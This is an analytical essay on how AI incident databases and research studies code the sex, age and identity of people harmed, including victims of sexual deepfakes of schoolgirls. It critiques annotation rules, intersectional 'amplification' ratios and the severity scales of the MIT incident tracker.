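The AI Incident Database describes its field for the basis of a harm in three ways, which could lead to different answers about whether to enter "sex" for a record of fake nudes of schoolgirls. In its list of taxonomies, the field is named "Harm Distribution Basis". The question on the *CSETv1_Annotator-3* page is about harms that were "potentially unevenly distributed among people". The question on the charts page is on what basis there was "differential treatment", with an explanation that this covers bias and fairness issues concerning AI.

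The case clearly fits both of the first two descriptions, since all the victims were girls. The third is harder to apply because the boys, not the image generator, singled out girls. But the annotation rules define differential treatment as treating a group or individual differently because of a protected characteristic, and they don't require that the AI do this. Boys who make sexual images only of girls could easily meet that definition.

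The rules also require clear evidence, and annotators should not mark discrimination "based on expectation alone". This is sensible for a hiring tool, since an annotator who believes that such tools are usually biased should not assume that this one was. But a news story about a man who made a deepfake of one female colleague seldom explains why he chose her. The annotator may know that published deepfakes mostly depict women, but that is an expectation about deepfakes in general. A story about twelve victims, all girls, is much better evidence. If annotators followed the rule strictly, they would tend to mark discrimination in cases with many victims and not in cases with only one.

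A separate field for detrimental content includes deepfakes and sexual abuse material, along with misinformation and scam emails. Another field records whether a minor was involved. CSET keeps this separate from "age" because US federal law protects only people over 40 from age discrimination, so the 8 incidents under "age" don't show how many incidents involved children. An annotator could mark detrimental content, a minor and "sex" for the same incident, but might see less need to add "sex" after marking the other two.

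The published totals don't show how CSET's annotators handled these cases, because they don't divide the 21 incidents under "sex" by type of harm. An analyst would have to read the individual annotations, and the annotators might have handled one deepfake case differently from the next. Their choices could change the ranking in the table. Hoffmann found dozens of incidents of non-consensual intimate imagery in the whole AIID. If CSET had kept annotating and entered "sex" for all of them, sex could have come close to race, although new racial cases would also have appeared.

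CSET also narrowed the kinds of harm it recorded. The first edition put 18 of its 100 incidents under psychological harm. The second records only three kinds of intangible harm, meaning harm that nobody can observe directly: detrimental content, differential treatment, and harm to rights or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase describe the harm of deepfake pornography as reputational and psychological, but the second edition has no category for either. They say they chose the three kinds partly because annotators can judge them with enough certainty. Annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms than about injuries or financial losses. In one such incident, a football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that harmed him.

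### Harm from errors and harm that people aim

Face recognition is the best-known source of AI harm that falls unequally on groups. Police use the software to compare a suspect's photograph with a large collection of faces, and it suggests people who look similar. If it suggests the wrong person and officers rely on it too heavily, they may arrest someone innocent. Hoffmann counted at least eleven incidents of wrongful arrest in the AIID by October 2025 and classified them as AI failures, a category that covers errors, malfunctions and biased output.

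One wrongful arrest is not enough to show that a system is worse for one group, so the evidence comes from tests on many faces. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested how well three commercial systems guessed a person's sex from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from six countries. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. For the separate task of matching a face to a name, NIST reported in 2019 that many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Both results are too old to describe the accuracy of today's systems.

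The AIID's record of the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid links errors to particular groups more directly. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid stores used face recognition to look for likely shoplifters, and allegedly misidentified women and Black, Latino and Asian shoppers disproportionately. A settlement with the Federal Trade Commission barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. An annotator would find it far easier to enter "race" and "sex" for this case than for a story about one fake nude, because the complaint is itself about unequal treatment.

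Hoffmann identifies six mechanisms of harm. The three intentional ones are systems designed to do harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. The three unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and putting a working system in the wrong setting. She derived these mechanisms from more than 200 incidents and tested them on a random set of 200. Nudification tools are her main civilian example of systems designed to do harm.

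The practical difference is what would happen if the technology worked perfectly. In one hypothetical case, a shop's cameras scan 10,000 people from each of two groups, A and B. In another, people try to make 100 fake nudes, 90 of girls and 10 of boys, with software that fails half the time.

| | Shoppers wrongly identified | Children depicted in fake nudes |
|---|---|---|
| System with errors | 10 in group A, 100 in group B | 5 boys, 45 girls |
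| System without errors | none in either group | 10 boys, 90 girls |

Removing the errors ends the first harm and its inequality, but it doubles the second harm and, if there are equal numbers of girls and boys, leaves girls nine times as likely as boys to be victims. Testing the model's accuracy by group would therefore reveal the cause of the first inequality but not of the second, which comes from the choices of the people using the tool.

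The remedies differ for the same reason. The early article on CSET's first edition suggested that more varied engineering teams could have prevented many of the unequal harms. This is plausible for a passport photo checker that works badly on dark-skinned women, because a developer might notice the problem in testing. A more varied team would not prevent the harm from a tool designed to produce fake nudes. Hoffmann suggests prohibiting the development and use of systems that cause harms society finds unacceptable. For AI failures, she recommends complaint procedures in which a person reviews the system's decision.

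Some harms result from both a fault in the technology and people's choice of victims. On TikTok, groups of users repeatedly reported posts by influencers from minority groups so that the platform's software would remove them automatically. The software made the mistake, but the users had chosen whom it would affect. Nudification tools that fail on pictures of men combine a bias in the technology with users' choice of victims. Hoffmann cautions that intent is a matter of degree, and that outsiders often cannot tell whether a tool was built for abuse or adapted for it.

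The AIID's "Women" label covers both biased systems and deliberate abuse. Amazon's hiring tool, which learned from old CVs to prefer men, and the Rite Aid case are on the same page as the deepfakes of streamers. A rising total could mean that systems were becoming less fair or that more men were using them against women. To tell these apart, an analyst would need to combine the group label with a field for intent. CSET's second edition has such a field, which records whether the developers or deployers meant the system to cause harm. In the first edition, annotators judged 72 of the 100 incidents to be accidents and only 4 to be deliberate or expected. The first edition's designers were working mostly with accidents, which may explain why CSET's later questions about groups fit biased systems better than deliberate abuse.

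### Reasons to record less

The strongest objection to recording more about victims is that it could expose them. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave out unnecessary names and ask researchers not to identify private individuals merely because a source names them. But group labels can also identify people. The label "girls" reveals almost nothing about who was harmed at a school with 800 pupils. Combined with the name of a small school, a year group and a disability, it could identify a single child. A label for sexual orientation could also reveal something a victim had told nobody.

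Recording a victim's sex and broad age band carries much less risk. Most news reports of school cases already say that the victims were girls, so repeating this in a standard field reveals nothing new. For race, disability and sexual orientation, a database could publish only totals across many incidents and hide any total below, say, ten. This would make small groups harder to study, a real drawback because the AIID probably already under-represents harms to marginalised groups, as its editors acknowledge.

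Editors may also get the labels wrong. Reports often omit a victim's race or sexual orientation, and guessing from a name or photograph is unreliable. Such guesses can do harm, as in an AIID incident where a networking app for women used AI to judge users' sex from their faces and allegedly excluded transgender women.

Even a small error rate can hide a large concentration. Suppose that 97 of 100 victims are female, a rate ratio of about 32. If editors record the wrong sex for 5% of victims, the expected counts are

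$$\text{recorded female} = 97\times0.95 + 3\times0.05 = 92.3 \qquad \text{recorded male} = 3\times0.95 + 97\times0.05 = 7.7$$

and the rate ratio falls to about 12. The true number of male victims is so small that a few misrecorded girls more than double it. Random mistakes of this kind make the harm look less concentrated than it is, so editors should enter "not stated" when a source gives no sex. Analysts could then report how many records lacked the information.

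Data protection law also gives some reason for caution, depending on the characteristic recorded. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of information about an identifiable person's racial or ethnic origin, health, sex life or sexual orientation, with exceptions for purposes such as research. Sex and age are not on that list. A record that names a victim of sexual images might still count as information about her sex life, which is a further reason to leave out the name. The regulation does not apply to truly anonymous statistics, so it would not stop a database from publishing how many incidents harmed girls and how many harmed boys.

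## What researchers found when they coded the victims afterwards

Since 2024, several research teams have added their own labels for the people harmed in AI incident databases, because the databases' own fields are too incomplete to total. Some teams labelled victims by their relation to the AI system, such as user or outsider, and others by social identity, such as sex, age or race. Only identity labels can show that a harm is concentrated on women and girls. One team looked at combinations of identities and reported that harm to adolescent girls is amplified, but the size of that effect is hard to interpret without the baseline.

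### Incidents involving diversity

In *AI for All*, Shams, Zowghi and Bano (2024) read 551 incidents from the AIID and 575 from the AIAAIC Repository. They sorted each one by hand as related to diversity and inclusion, unrelated, or needing more information. For related incidents, they also noted the reason and the characteristic involved, such as gender or religion.

The researchers judged 189 of the AIID's 551 incidents (34%) to be related and linked 60 of them to gender. Across both databases, almost half were related, and race, gender and age were the most common characteristics. If that figure covers all 1,126 entries, more than half of AIAAIC's must have been related, so the same people applying the same criteria found a much higher share in AIAAIC than in the AIID.

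The 60 gender incidents make up 11% of the AIID sample. CSET's annotators, working on the same database, marked sex as a basis of harm in 13% of the incidents in their first edition and about 7% in their second. The three samples cover similar years, so differences in sampling and coding rules probably explain much of the variation.

To check their criteria, Shams and colleagues chose ten thought-provoking incidents and gave them to seven AI researchers and practitioners, who sorted them separately and wrote down their reasons. Six of the seven then discussed the results in focus groups and criticised a decision tree for classifying incidents. Such hard cases help expose vague criteria, but they can't show how often the team mislabelled the other 1,116 incidents.

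The study contains little about sexual deepfakes, partly because the team collected the AIID incidents in July 2023, before the cases at Almendralejo and Westfield became public. Another reason is its definition of diversity and inclusion in AI, which concerns the "inclusion of humans with diverse attributes and perspectives" in data, systems and governance. A hiring tool that marks women down clearly fits that definition, but a nudification tool that works as intended is a doubtful case, as it was for CSET.

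### Users and outsiders

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues labelled victims by their relation to the system. They went through the AIID and AIAAIC by hand and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. They left out the OECD's monitor because software curates it and its definition of an incident is broader. Two coders trained together on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and settled every disagreement by discussion.

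Researchers could assign each incident up to two of seven kinds of harmed party. Three kinds had dealt with the system directly and intentionally: individual users, organisations that used it, and its developers or deployers. The other four were outsiders: individuals, organisations, communities and society at large.

Most incidents harmed outsiders. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents, more than any other cause. Harms to autonomy, the largest category, fell on outside individuals or organisations in all but one case, often through impersonation. Where the coders recorded both malicious use and psychological harm, the incident usually involved pornographic material depicting someone who did not know about it. These results support the point that safeguards for a product's customers would miss most victims of sexual deepfakes.

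They do not show who those victims were. Li and colleagues' example of an "individual beyond the end user" is a person who appears in a deepfake without knowing it. That description fits both a girl at Westfield and a company director whose cloned voice helped a gang steal money.

Two of the coding rules also affect how harms to individual victims were recorded. When an incident involved more than two types of harm, the coders kept only the two most severe, judging severity partly by the size of the party harmed, so a harm to society could be recorded instead of a harm to one girl. When a report did not establish whether harm had occurred, the coders assumed the worst. In one case, a chatbot had persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they coded the incident as though the advice had been wrong.

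A 2024 study by De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Li and colleagues about users. A language model classified 639 incident reports involving all kinds of AI, and in the vast majority the person harmed was the one interacting with the system. Most of the harms were also not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the technology. For example, a driver whose car steers into a barrier is a user, but the subject of a deepfake is not. A third study, by Hutiri and colleagues, looked only at speech generators and, like Li and colleagues, found that most harms fell on people who weren't using the system.

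This explanation is plausible, and it means that the share of incidents in which users are the victims depends on when someone downloads the database. Suppose that share is 90% for older kinds of AI and 20% for generative AI. Across the whole database, it would be 76% if one-fifth of incidents involve generative AI (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20%) and 48% if three-fifths do.

The definition of "interacting" may matter as much. Software that ranks job applicants affects them, but most never chose to deal with it. Li and colleagues require direct and intentional interaction, so they would treat most applicants as outsiders. A looser definition would count the same applicants as interacting with the system. Coding one set of incidents under both definitions would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of definition.

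Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, avoided the problem by giving such people their own category. They analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AIID on 10 March 2025, and developed their categories as they read the harmed-party tags and descriptions. Two of them labelled the incidents and checked each other's work. An incident could have several labels.

- **User:** someone harmed while using the system directly.
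- **Participant:** someone who had to deal with AI because of something else, such as a job application.
- **Public:** someone harmed in ordinary civic life, for example while walking down the street or visiting a hospital.
- **Prominent:** a well-known person harmed because of being well known, for example by impersonation.
- **Vulnerable individual:** someone harmed because of a protected characteristic.
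- **Employee, organisation and nature** are the other three.

Most labels in the list describe roles, but "vulnerable individual" describes identity. Its examples are elderly people targeted by scammers and people disproportionately affected because they are poor, although most discrimination law does not cover poverty. The category combines women, racial minorities, pensioners and the poor, so a rise in its total could come from any of these groups. The label also requires a judgement about cause, since a coder can apply it to a schoolgirl in a fake nude only after deciding that the boys chose her because she was a girl.

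### Four victims under three kinds of coding

The table gives the labels that four people would probably receive.

| Person harmed | Li and colleagues | Richards and colleagues | Identity coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girl whose classmates make a fake nude of her | Individual beyond the end user | Vulnerable individual, if the coder thinks her sex was the reason | Female, adolescent |
| Female politician in a sexual deepfake | Individual beyond the end user | Prominent, perhaps also vulnerable individual | Female, adult, politician |
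| Woman whom hiring software ranks below men | Individual beyond the end user | Participant and vulnerable individual | Female, adult |
| Man who follows a chatbot's dangerous medical advice | End user (individual) | User | Male, adult |

The first three people have the same label in the column for Li and colleagues, although they suffered very different harms. Only the last column would let an analyst work out what share of the victims were women or girls.

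Coding only victims' identity would also leave out their relation to the AI system. A girl harmed by a chatbot she uses and a girl whose classmates make a fake nude of her would both be recorded as female adolescents. Recording their relation to the system as well takes only one more field.

### Identities extracted by a language model

Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time*, coded identities on a much larger scale. They gave a language model a fixed rubric for what to look for and how to label it, and used the model to code 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents in the AIID. For each incident, the model identified the harmed subjects and their identity categories, such as age, gender, race, class and political identity. It found 1,513 harmed subjects, with 98% accuracy.

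A "subject" is probably not always one person. The average is only 1.26 subjects per incident, although the database includes cases with dozens of known victims. If the model had listed the 60 victims at Lancaster Country Day School separately, they would make up 4% of all subjects. More likely, the model normally records a group of classmates as a single subject. If so, the 1,513 subjects are closer to a count of incidents than of victims.

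Accuracy is a poor measure for rare labels, even when it is as high as 98%. If 45 of the 1,513 subjects were adolescent girls, a model that never used that label would be right about the other 1,468 and score 97%, but it would miss every girl. Cohen's kappa, which like Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, would be 0 for such a model.

A later study by Bogucka, Quercia and colleagues, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger et al., 2026), compares 9,001 incidents from three databases with company filings. Two language models coded the incidents. On a sample of 100, the main model had a kappa of 0.92 against a human coder across all the labels. The two models' agreement with each other on who was harmed was lower, at 0.76 to 0.83. Both models come from the same company and may share mistakes, so agreement with the human coder is better evidence of accuracy. The study labels each victim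 only as an individual, a group, an organisation, society or nature. These labels suit a question about company disclosure, but the largest of these datasets therefore has no information on sex or age.

The studies compare as follows.

| Study | Incidents | Coders | Victims labelled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shams and colleagues | 1,126 | Researchers, with a ten-incident check by outsiders | Identity, for diversity-related incidents |
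| Li and colleagues | 499 | Two researchers, by consensus | Relation to the system |
| Richards and colleagues | 962 | Two researchers, with cross-checking | Mostly role, with one identity category |
| Bogucka and colleagues | 1,200 | Language model with a rubric | Identity, including combinations |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | 9,001 | Two language models, with a human check | Individual, group, organisation, society or nature |

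Bogucka and colleagues found that age and political identity appeared in recorded harms about as often as race and gender. CSET recorded far fewer incidents under age or ideology than under race. Part of the gap comes from CSET's rules, under which annotators looked for differential treatment and recorded the involvement of minors in a separate field. An annotator looking for discrimination might not, for example, have recorded the political identity of a politician impersonated in a deepfake.

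Journalists also mention some identities more readily than others. They are likely to say that a wrongly arrested man was Black and less likely to say that a crash victim was white. Class is even harder to code, because few reports state it and a coder has to infer it from someone's job or neighbourhood. Even if the model labelled every report correctly, it could still undercount identities that journalists take for granted.

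### What "up to three times" could mean

Bogucka and colleagues' main finding concerns intersectional harm, which arises from a combination of identities and would not occur, or would occur differently, for each identity alone. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined "intersectionality" in 1989 to describe discrimination against Black women that went beyond what they faced as Black people or as women. Shams and colleagues give the example of the dating app subscription Tinder Plus, which charged more to users over 30 and to gay and lesbian users aged 18 to 29. An audit that compared only age groups would have found the higher price for users over 30 but could easily have missed the one for younger gay and lesbian users.

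Bogucka and colleagues report that harm is amplified "up to three times at specific intersections", and name adolescent girls, lower-class people of colour and upper-class political elites. Their abstract, the part most people will quote, gives no baseline for the threefold figure. The baseline matters a lot, as a hypothetical town of 100,000 residents shows. Half the residents are female, and 20,000 are adolescents, split evenly between girls and boys. A local database lists 1,000 residents harmed by AI.

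| Victims | Female | Male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescents | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 210 | 690 | 900 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Nine girls in every 1,000 were harmed. Whether that is a lot depends on the comparison.

| Comparison for the 90 girls | Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Number expected if victims' sex and age were unrelated | 90 / 30 | 3.0 |
| Rate among adolescent boys | 9 / 1 | 9.0 |
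| Rate among all adolescents | 9 / 5 | 1.8 |
| Rate among all women and girls | 9 / 6 | 1.5 |
| Rate among all residents | 9 / 10 | 0.9 |

So the girls are three times as numerous as expected, and slightly less likely than the average resident to be victims. Both statements are true. The first row is the only one that needs no population figures, so a ratio derived from incident reports is most likely to be of that type. In general it is

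$$\text{amplification}=\frac{n_{gf}}{n_g\,n_f/N}$$

where $N$ is the number of harmed subjects, $n_f$ the number who are female, $n_g$ the number who are adolescent and $n_{gf}$ the number who are both. In the town, 300 × 100 / 1,000 gives the expected 30.

This ratio can never exceed $N/n_f$, because there cannot be more adolescent girls than adolescents. If half of all harmed subjects were female, the ratio for adolescent girls could be at most 2, even if every adolescent victim were a girl. It can reach 3 only if women and girls are at most a third of the subjects. A database could therefore show a falling amplification for adolescent girls simply because it had recorded more harm to adult women.

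A high ratio is also better evidence of harm for some groups than for others. Members of parliament are usually well off, so upper-class politicians would be over-represented among victims relative to what we would expect if class and politics were unrelated, regardless of how AI affected them. The same applies to race and class in countries where people of colour are poorer on average. Sex and age are almost unrelated, since there are about as many girls as boys. Of the three groups that Bogucka and colleagues name, a high ratio would therefore be the best evidence of harm for adolescent girls.

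Even a high ratio does not prove an interaction. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a paper about testing language models for bias, criticises a common baseline it calls the "single-attribute criterion", under which researchers report a combination of identities if it fares worse than each identity alone. In its example, a model rates women three points higher on anxiety and Muslims four points higher on depression. A Muslim woman's total would then be seven points higher, more than for either identity alone, though the two identities have not interacted. The paper's own test keeps the effect of each identity and removes only the interaction. *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* reports that, in experiments with artificial data, the usual statistical measures of intersectional bias responded mostly to separate biases added together and often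 failed to detect true interactions.

The rate among girls matters for deciding whom to protect first, whether or not it comes from an interaction between age and gender, but the interaction matters when choosing a remedy. If girls face only the ordinary risks of being young and of being female, measures designed for children and for women may be enough. If boys single out female classmates in a way that neither set of measures anticipates, schools need something more specific.

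Combining identities also produces small groups, whose ratios of observed to expected subjects are more affected by chance. If an analyst expected 5 subjects in a group and found 15, the ratio would be 3, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.7 to 4.9. An analyst who examined dozens of combinations and reported the highest ratios would also include some that were high by chance.

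Press interest could produce the same pattern. Journalists are drawn to fake nudes at schools and deepfakes of presidents. The images that circulate mostly show girls, even though boys in Thorn's survey reported deepfake nudes as often as girls did. If the images that circulate are also the ones that reach newspapers, the AIID would overrepresent girls.

### Shares of recorded incidents

Even when victims are coded carefully, the sample includes only cases that journalists covered. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that the counts are still useful because so much harm goes unreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. This is a good argument for totals, but not for shares. If a database correctly lists 60 harmed girls among 1,000 victims, at least 60 girls were harmed,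 but girls' true share of all victims could be far below or far above 6%.

A group's share of victims can also change when the number of people harmed in that group hasn't. If the same database added 1,000 victims of voice-cloning scams, the girls' share would fall to 3%, though no fewer girls had been harmed.

In their study of incidents involving children, Jiao and colleagues use "prevalence" to mean frequency in their collection, not how often children in general come to harm. They warn that the high rank of sexualization reflects what the press reports. A child's growing dependence on a chatbot may do serious damage over months without producing an event that a newspaper could cover. Sexual deepfakes could therefore be over-represented relative to other harms to children, even if most individual cases go unrecorded.

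Li and colleagues published their full coded dataset, which includes the 198 incidents involving malicious use. Later researchers could reread the reports on those incidents, pick out the sexual deepfakes, and add the victims' sex and a broad age band. The result would still be a share of reported cases, but they could compare it with the share of girls in the IWF's images and the rates in surveys of victims.

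## How the severity of a harm is scored

A count of incidents gives a minor embarrassment the same weight as a death. Analysts can correct for this with the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to rate the severity of each incident. Its scale builds on CSET's definition of AI harm, which favours injuries that an outsider can observe. Under the scale's published wording, the Lancaster Country Day School case, with 60 identified victims, would probably score no higher than 3 out of 5 for any kind of harm, even if the images circulated for years.

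### CSET's test for AI harm

Hoffmann and Frase set four conditions: an entity (a person, place or thing), a harm event or harm issue that the entity experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and that system's behaviour. A harm event is harm that definitely happened, while a harm issue is harm that did not happen but reasonably could have.

Whether a harm counts as an AI harm depends mostly on whether it is directly linked to an AI system. The AI need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had failed to apply its brakes after maintenance, so the crash was not an AI harm, although the train ran on AI. A self-driving Uber did cause an AI harm when it killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because its software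 struggled to recognise a jaywalker as a pedestrian. Hoffmann and Frase use sexual deepfakes, which also have a direct link, to show that misuse of a working system can be an AI harm.

They then divide harms into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is material, so a third party can watch it happen or verify it later. Examples are a broken arm, lost income and a damaged car. Intangible harm can't be observed directly, even when its cause and consequences can. If a child cries after seeing a violent video, an observer can see the video and the tears, but the harm could exist without the tears. No harm is both, but one can lead to the other. For example, a girl's distress over a fake nude is intangible, and the bill for her therapy is tangible. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* describes separating the two as "trickier than first meets the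 eye".

For tangible harm, CSET's annotators also record how close it came to happening. If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits someone, that is an event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss, and if the junction is empty, it is an issue. The levels measure only how close the harm came, so a scraped knee and a death are both events. The annotators don't make these distinctions for intangible harm, because news reports rarely contain enough detail. Images that a student made and nobody else saw could get the same entry as images shared around a whole school.

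Psychological harm is intangible, and CSET's second edition does not record it. Dignitary injury, the harm of being treated as someone not entitled to respect, is also intangible, and annotators would have to enter it as a violation of rights. The field for detrimental content includes deepfakes, and a note on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page describes such content as "often not harmful" in itself but able to lead to injury, damage or loss. Annotators count people as injured only if they suffer physical harm, which can be as minor as a scraped elbow, so they would record no injuries for 60 pupils depicted in fake sexual images.

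The first edition rated overall severity. According to the AI Incident Database, annotators judged 46 of its 100 incidents negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, with 16 unclear. The severity definitions refer to injuries, deaths, money, property, politics and civil liberties, but not to psychological harm, which was among the harms the same annotators recorded most often. Hoffmann and Frase planned to add severity to the newer framework and described research on measuring it, especially for intangible harm, as unfinished.

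### The MIT tracker's scale

Simon Mylius built the tracker to rate severity automatically. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes two steps. First, a language model reads every report on an incident, summarises it and lists the harms by category. Then the model rates each listed harm without seeing the original reports, because journalists' commentary had been distorting the scores. This is a sensible precaution, but the second step cannot rate a harm that the first overlooks. If a newspaper mentions in passing that a girl stopped going to school, this affects the score only if the model lists it as a harm.

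The AI Incident Tracker (2025) originally scored severity from 0 to 10. A June 2025 update replaced that scale with five levels and clearer definitions, and Mylius reclassified the whole dataset. When MIT FutureTech used the five-level scale in a survey of experts, it published wording for each level for ten kinds of harm. Six of those kinds could be relevant to a sexual deepfake.

| Kind of harm | 1 Negligible | 2 Minor | 3 Substantial | 4 Severe | 5 Catastrophic |
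|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | None or minor injuries | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | 1 to 99 casualties | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's survival |
| Financial | Under $10,000 | Up to $1 million | Up to $100 million | Up to $10 billion | $100 billion or more |
| Toxic or malicious content | None to moderately offensive | Highly offensive content to harmful misinformation affecting thousands | Targeted harassment to incitement to violence affecting thousands | Large coordinated attacks to mass radicalisation | Breakdown of society, or of trust worldwide |
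| Differential treatment | None, or noticeable bias | Clear to systemic discrimination | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination | Oppression up to conditions like apartheid | Oppression on a global scale |
| Human and civil rights | None, or limited restrictions | Significant to severe restrictions affecting thousands | Major to widespread violations affecting thousands | Systematic violations affecting up to millions | Abolition of rights, up to a global catastrophe |
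| Privacy | None, or a contained breach of basic data | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Over 1 million people | Total surveillance, or global loss of privacy |

The other four are damage to infrastructure, property and the environment, and harm to democratic norms.

The levels mostly measure the size of a harm. In the privacy row, levels 2 and 3 differ only in the number of people affected, so a leak of 1,001 people's addresses scores higher than the publication of one woman's medical history. Mylius does not claim that a 3 in one row is as bad as a 3 in another. But MIT FutureTech told the experts in its survey to use the highest level whenever a risk involved several kinds of harm, which makes sense only if the levels are roughly comparable across rows.

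According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* page, the tracker now has 13 categories, including psychological harm and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Level 1 still covers incidents with no reported harm of a given type, so a victim whose distress no journalist described gets the same score as someone who suffered none.

### How accurate the scores are

Mylius spot-checked the early scores and found that a human reader would have scored about 20% of incidents one or two points differently, with disagreement more common where the criteria were qualitative. The scale has since changed, so a two-point difference would be larger now.

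The MIT AI Risk Initiative ran a more careful check in 2026. Two experts independently rated ten incidents for ten kinds of harm each, which gave 100 pairs of ratings, and then agreed on consensus ratings for testing the language models. The Initiative measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa,

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

where $O_{ij}$ is the share of cases in which one rater chose level $i$ and the other level $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share that chance would produce. Squaring the difference makes a disagreement between 1 and 4 count nine times as much as one between 1 and 2. The two experts reached 0.31 on severity (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which the usual convention calls "fair".

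That figure is not as bad as it looks, because most incidents cause no harm of most kinds. Suppose that, out of 100 ratings, both experts had given a 1 (negligible) on 84 and a 2 on four. On the other 12, one expert had given a 1 and the other a 2, with each giving the higher rating six times. They would have matched on 88% of ratings, but kappa would be only 0.33. However, they would have agreed on only 4 of the 16 ratings that either of them put above negligible, which are the ratings that matter for ranking harms.

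Several models matched or beat the human baseline on severity. That baseline was low, and the comparison was uneven because each model was tested against a consensus that had already removed some individual errors. Only two of the ten incidents were in the malicious actors domain, so the pilot provides almost no evidence of how well the models score sexual deepfakes. The Initiative plans a larger study.

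Summary statistics can mislead even when the individual ratings are right. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the tracker's data on 1,498 incidents, in which each kind of harm is rated for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the model infers. The paper first calculates how far each category's ratings lean towards the upper levels. For direct harm, malicious content scored highest, at 0.359, and environmental damage lowest, at 0.250.

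Their second measure, a version of the Gini index used for income inequality, combines the three ratings and nearly reverses the order. Environmental damage came first at 0.461, and malicious content last at 0.359. The index is high when incidents cluster at one level, whether that level is high or low. By the formula, a category in which every rating was a 1 would get 0.462, so environmental damage leads because the incidents caused almost none. In an earlier version of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page reported only one incident with a direct environmental score above 1. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high value does not mean greater severity, but they still suggest that the leading categories, which here start with environmental damage, may deserve closer examination when governments or companies set priorities.

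### Scoring the Lancaster case

Lancaster is a good case to score by hand because the authorities identified a definite number of victims, all but one of them minors.

| Kind of harm | Score on the reported facts | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1 | Self-harm that needed hospital treatment: 2. A death: 3 |
| Financial | 1 | Direct costs of $10,000 or more across all the families: 2 |
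| Toxic or malicious content | 2 or 3 | How the scorer reads "affecting thousands" |
| Differential treatment | 1 or 2 | Whether choosing girls as targets counts as discrimination |
| Human and civil rights | 1 | Thousands of victims |
| Privacy | 2 | More than 1,000 victims: 3 |
| The other four | 1 | Nothing likely |

The most important score depends on what the phrase "affecting thousands" covers. Level 3 for malicious content ranges from targeted harassment to "incitement to violence affecting thousands". If the phrase covers only incitement, the case is targeted harassment and scores 3. If it also covers harassment, 60 victims are too few, and the images score 2 as highly offensive content.

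The physical and financial scores depend on facts that news reports seldom contain. Most articles appear within weeks of the discovery, while self-harm or therapy may come months later, and families have good reason to keep both private. The financial threshold for level 2 is only about $167 per victim, so a few counselling sessions each would meet it if the scorer counted them as a direct cost. The tracker's inferred ratings are meant to cover harm that reports don't mention, but here the model would have little evidence to base them on.

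Other effects could barely change the scores even if they were reported in full. Months of missed lessons have no separate row, and as a restriction on the right to education they would stay at level 1 unless thousands of children were affected. Years of recirculation would not change the privacy score, because it depends on how many people had their data leaked, not on how many strangers saw it.

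Giudici and colleagues give ratings for three incidents, which offer some idea of how the model applies the scale. The Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people, scored 4 for direct physical harm, as the scale's wording requires. Incident 1 in the AIID, in which a YouTube app for children showed them unsuitable videos, scored 3 for malicious content. That is at least as high as the score for the Lancaster images, presumably because the app had far more viewers than a school has pupils.

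The two newer categories should help. The child sexual exploitation and abuse category clearly fits 59 of the Lancaster victims. Harm to an adult woman depicted in the same way could only be scored under the psychological category, and the score would depend on how much a journalist had found out about her state of mind.

### What victims describe

Most research on the effects of image-based sexual abuse concerns real images. Samantha Bates interviewed 18 female survivors for *Revenge Porn and Mental Health* (2017) and found post-traumatic stress, anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts. *"It's Torture for the Soul"* (McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) drew on interviews with 75 victims in the UK, Australia and New Zealand. Many described a break between their lives before and after the abuse, and a constant fear that the images would resurface. People who agree to such interviews may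 have suffered more than average, so these studies show what the harm can be like but can't establish how common it is.

Surveys give a broader picture but less detail. In *Nonconsensual Pornography Among U.S. Adults* (2020), Ruvalcaba and Eaton surveyed 3,044 people and found that about one in 12 had been victims. The victims had worse mental health and more physical symptoms than the other respondents. The study surveyed each person only once, so it can't show how much of the difference the abuse caused. People who were already unwell, or in a violent relationship, may have been easier targets.

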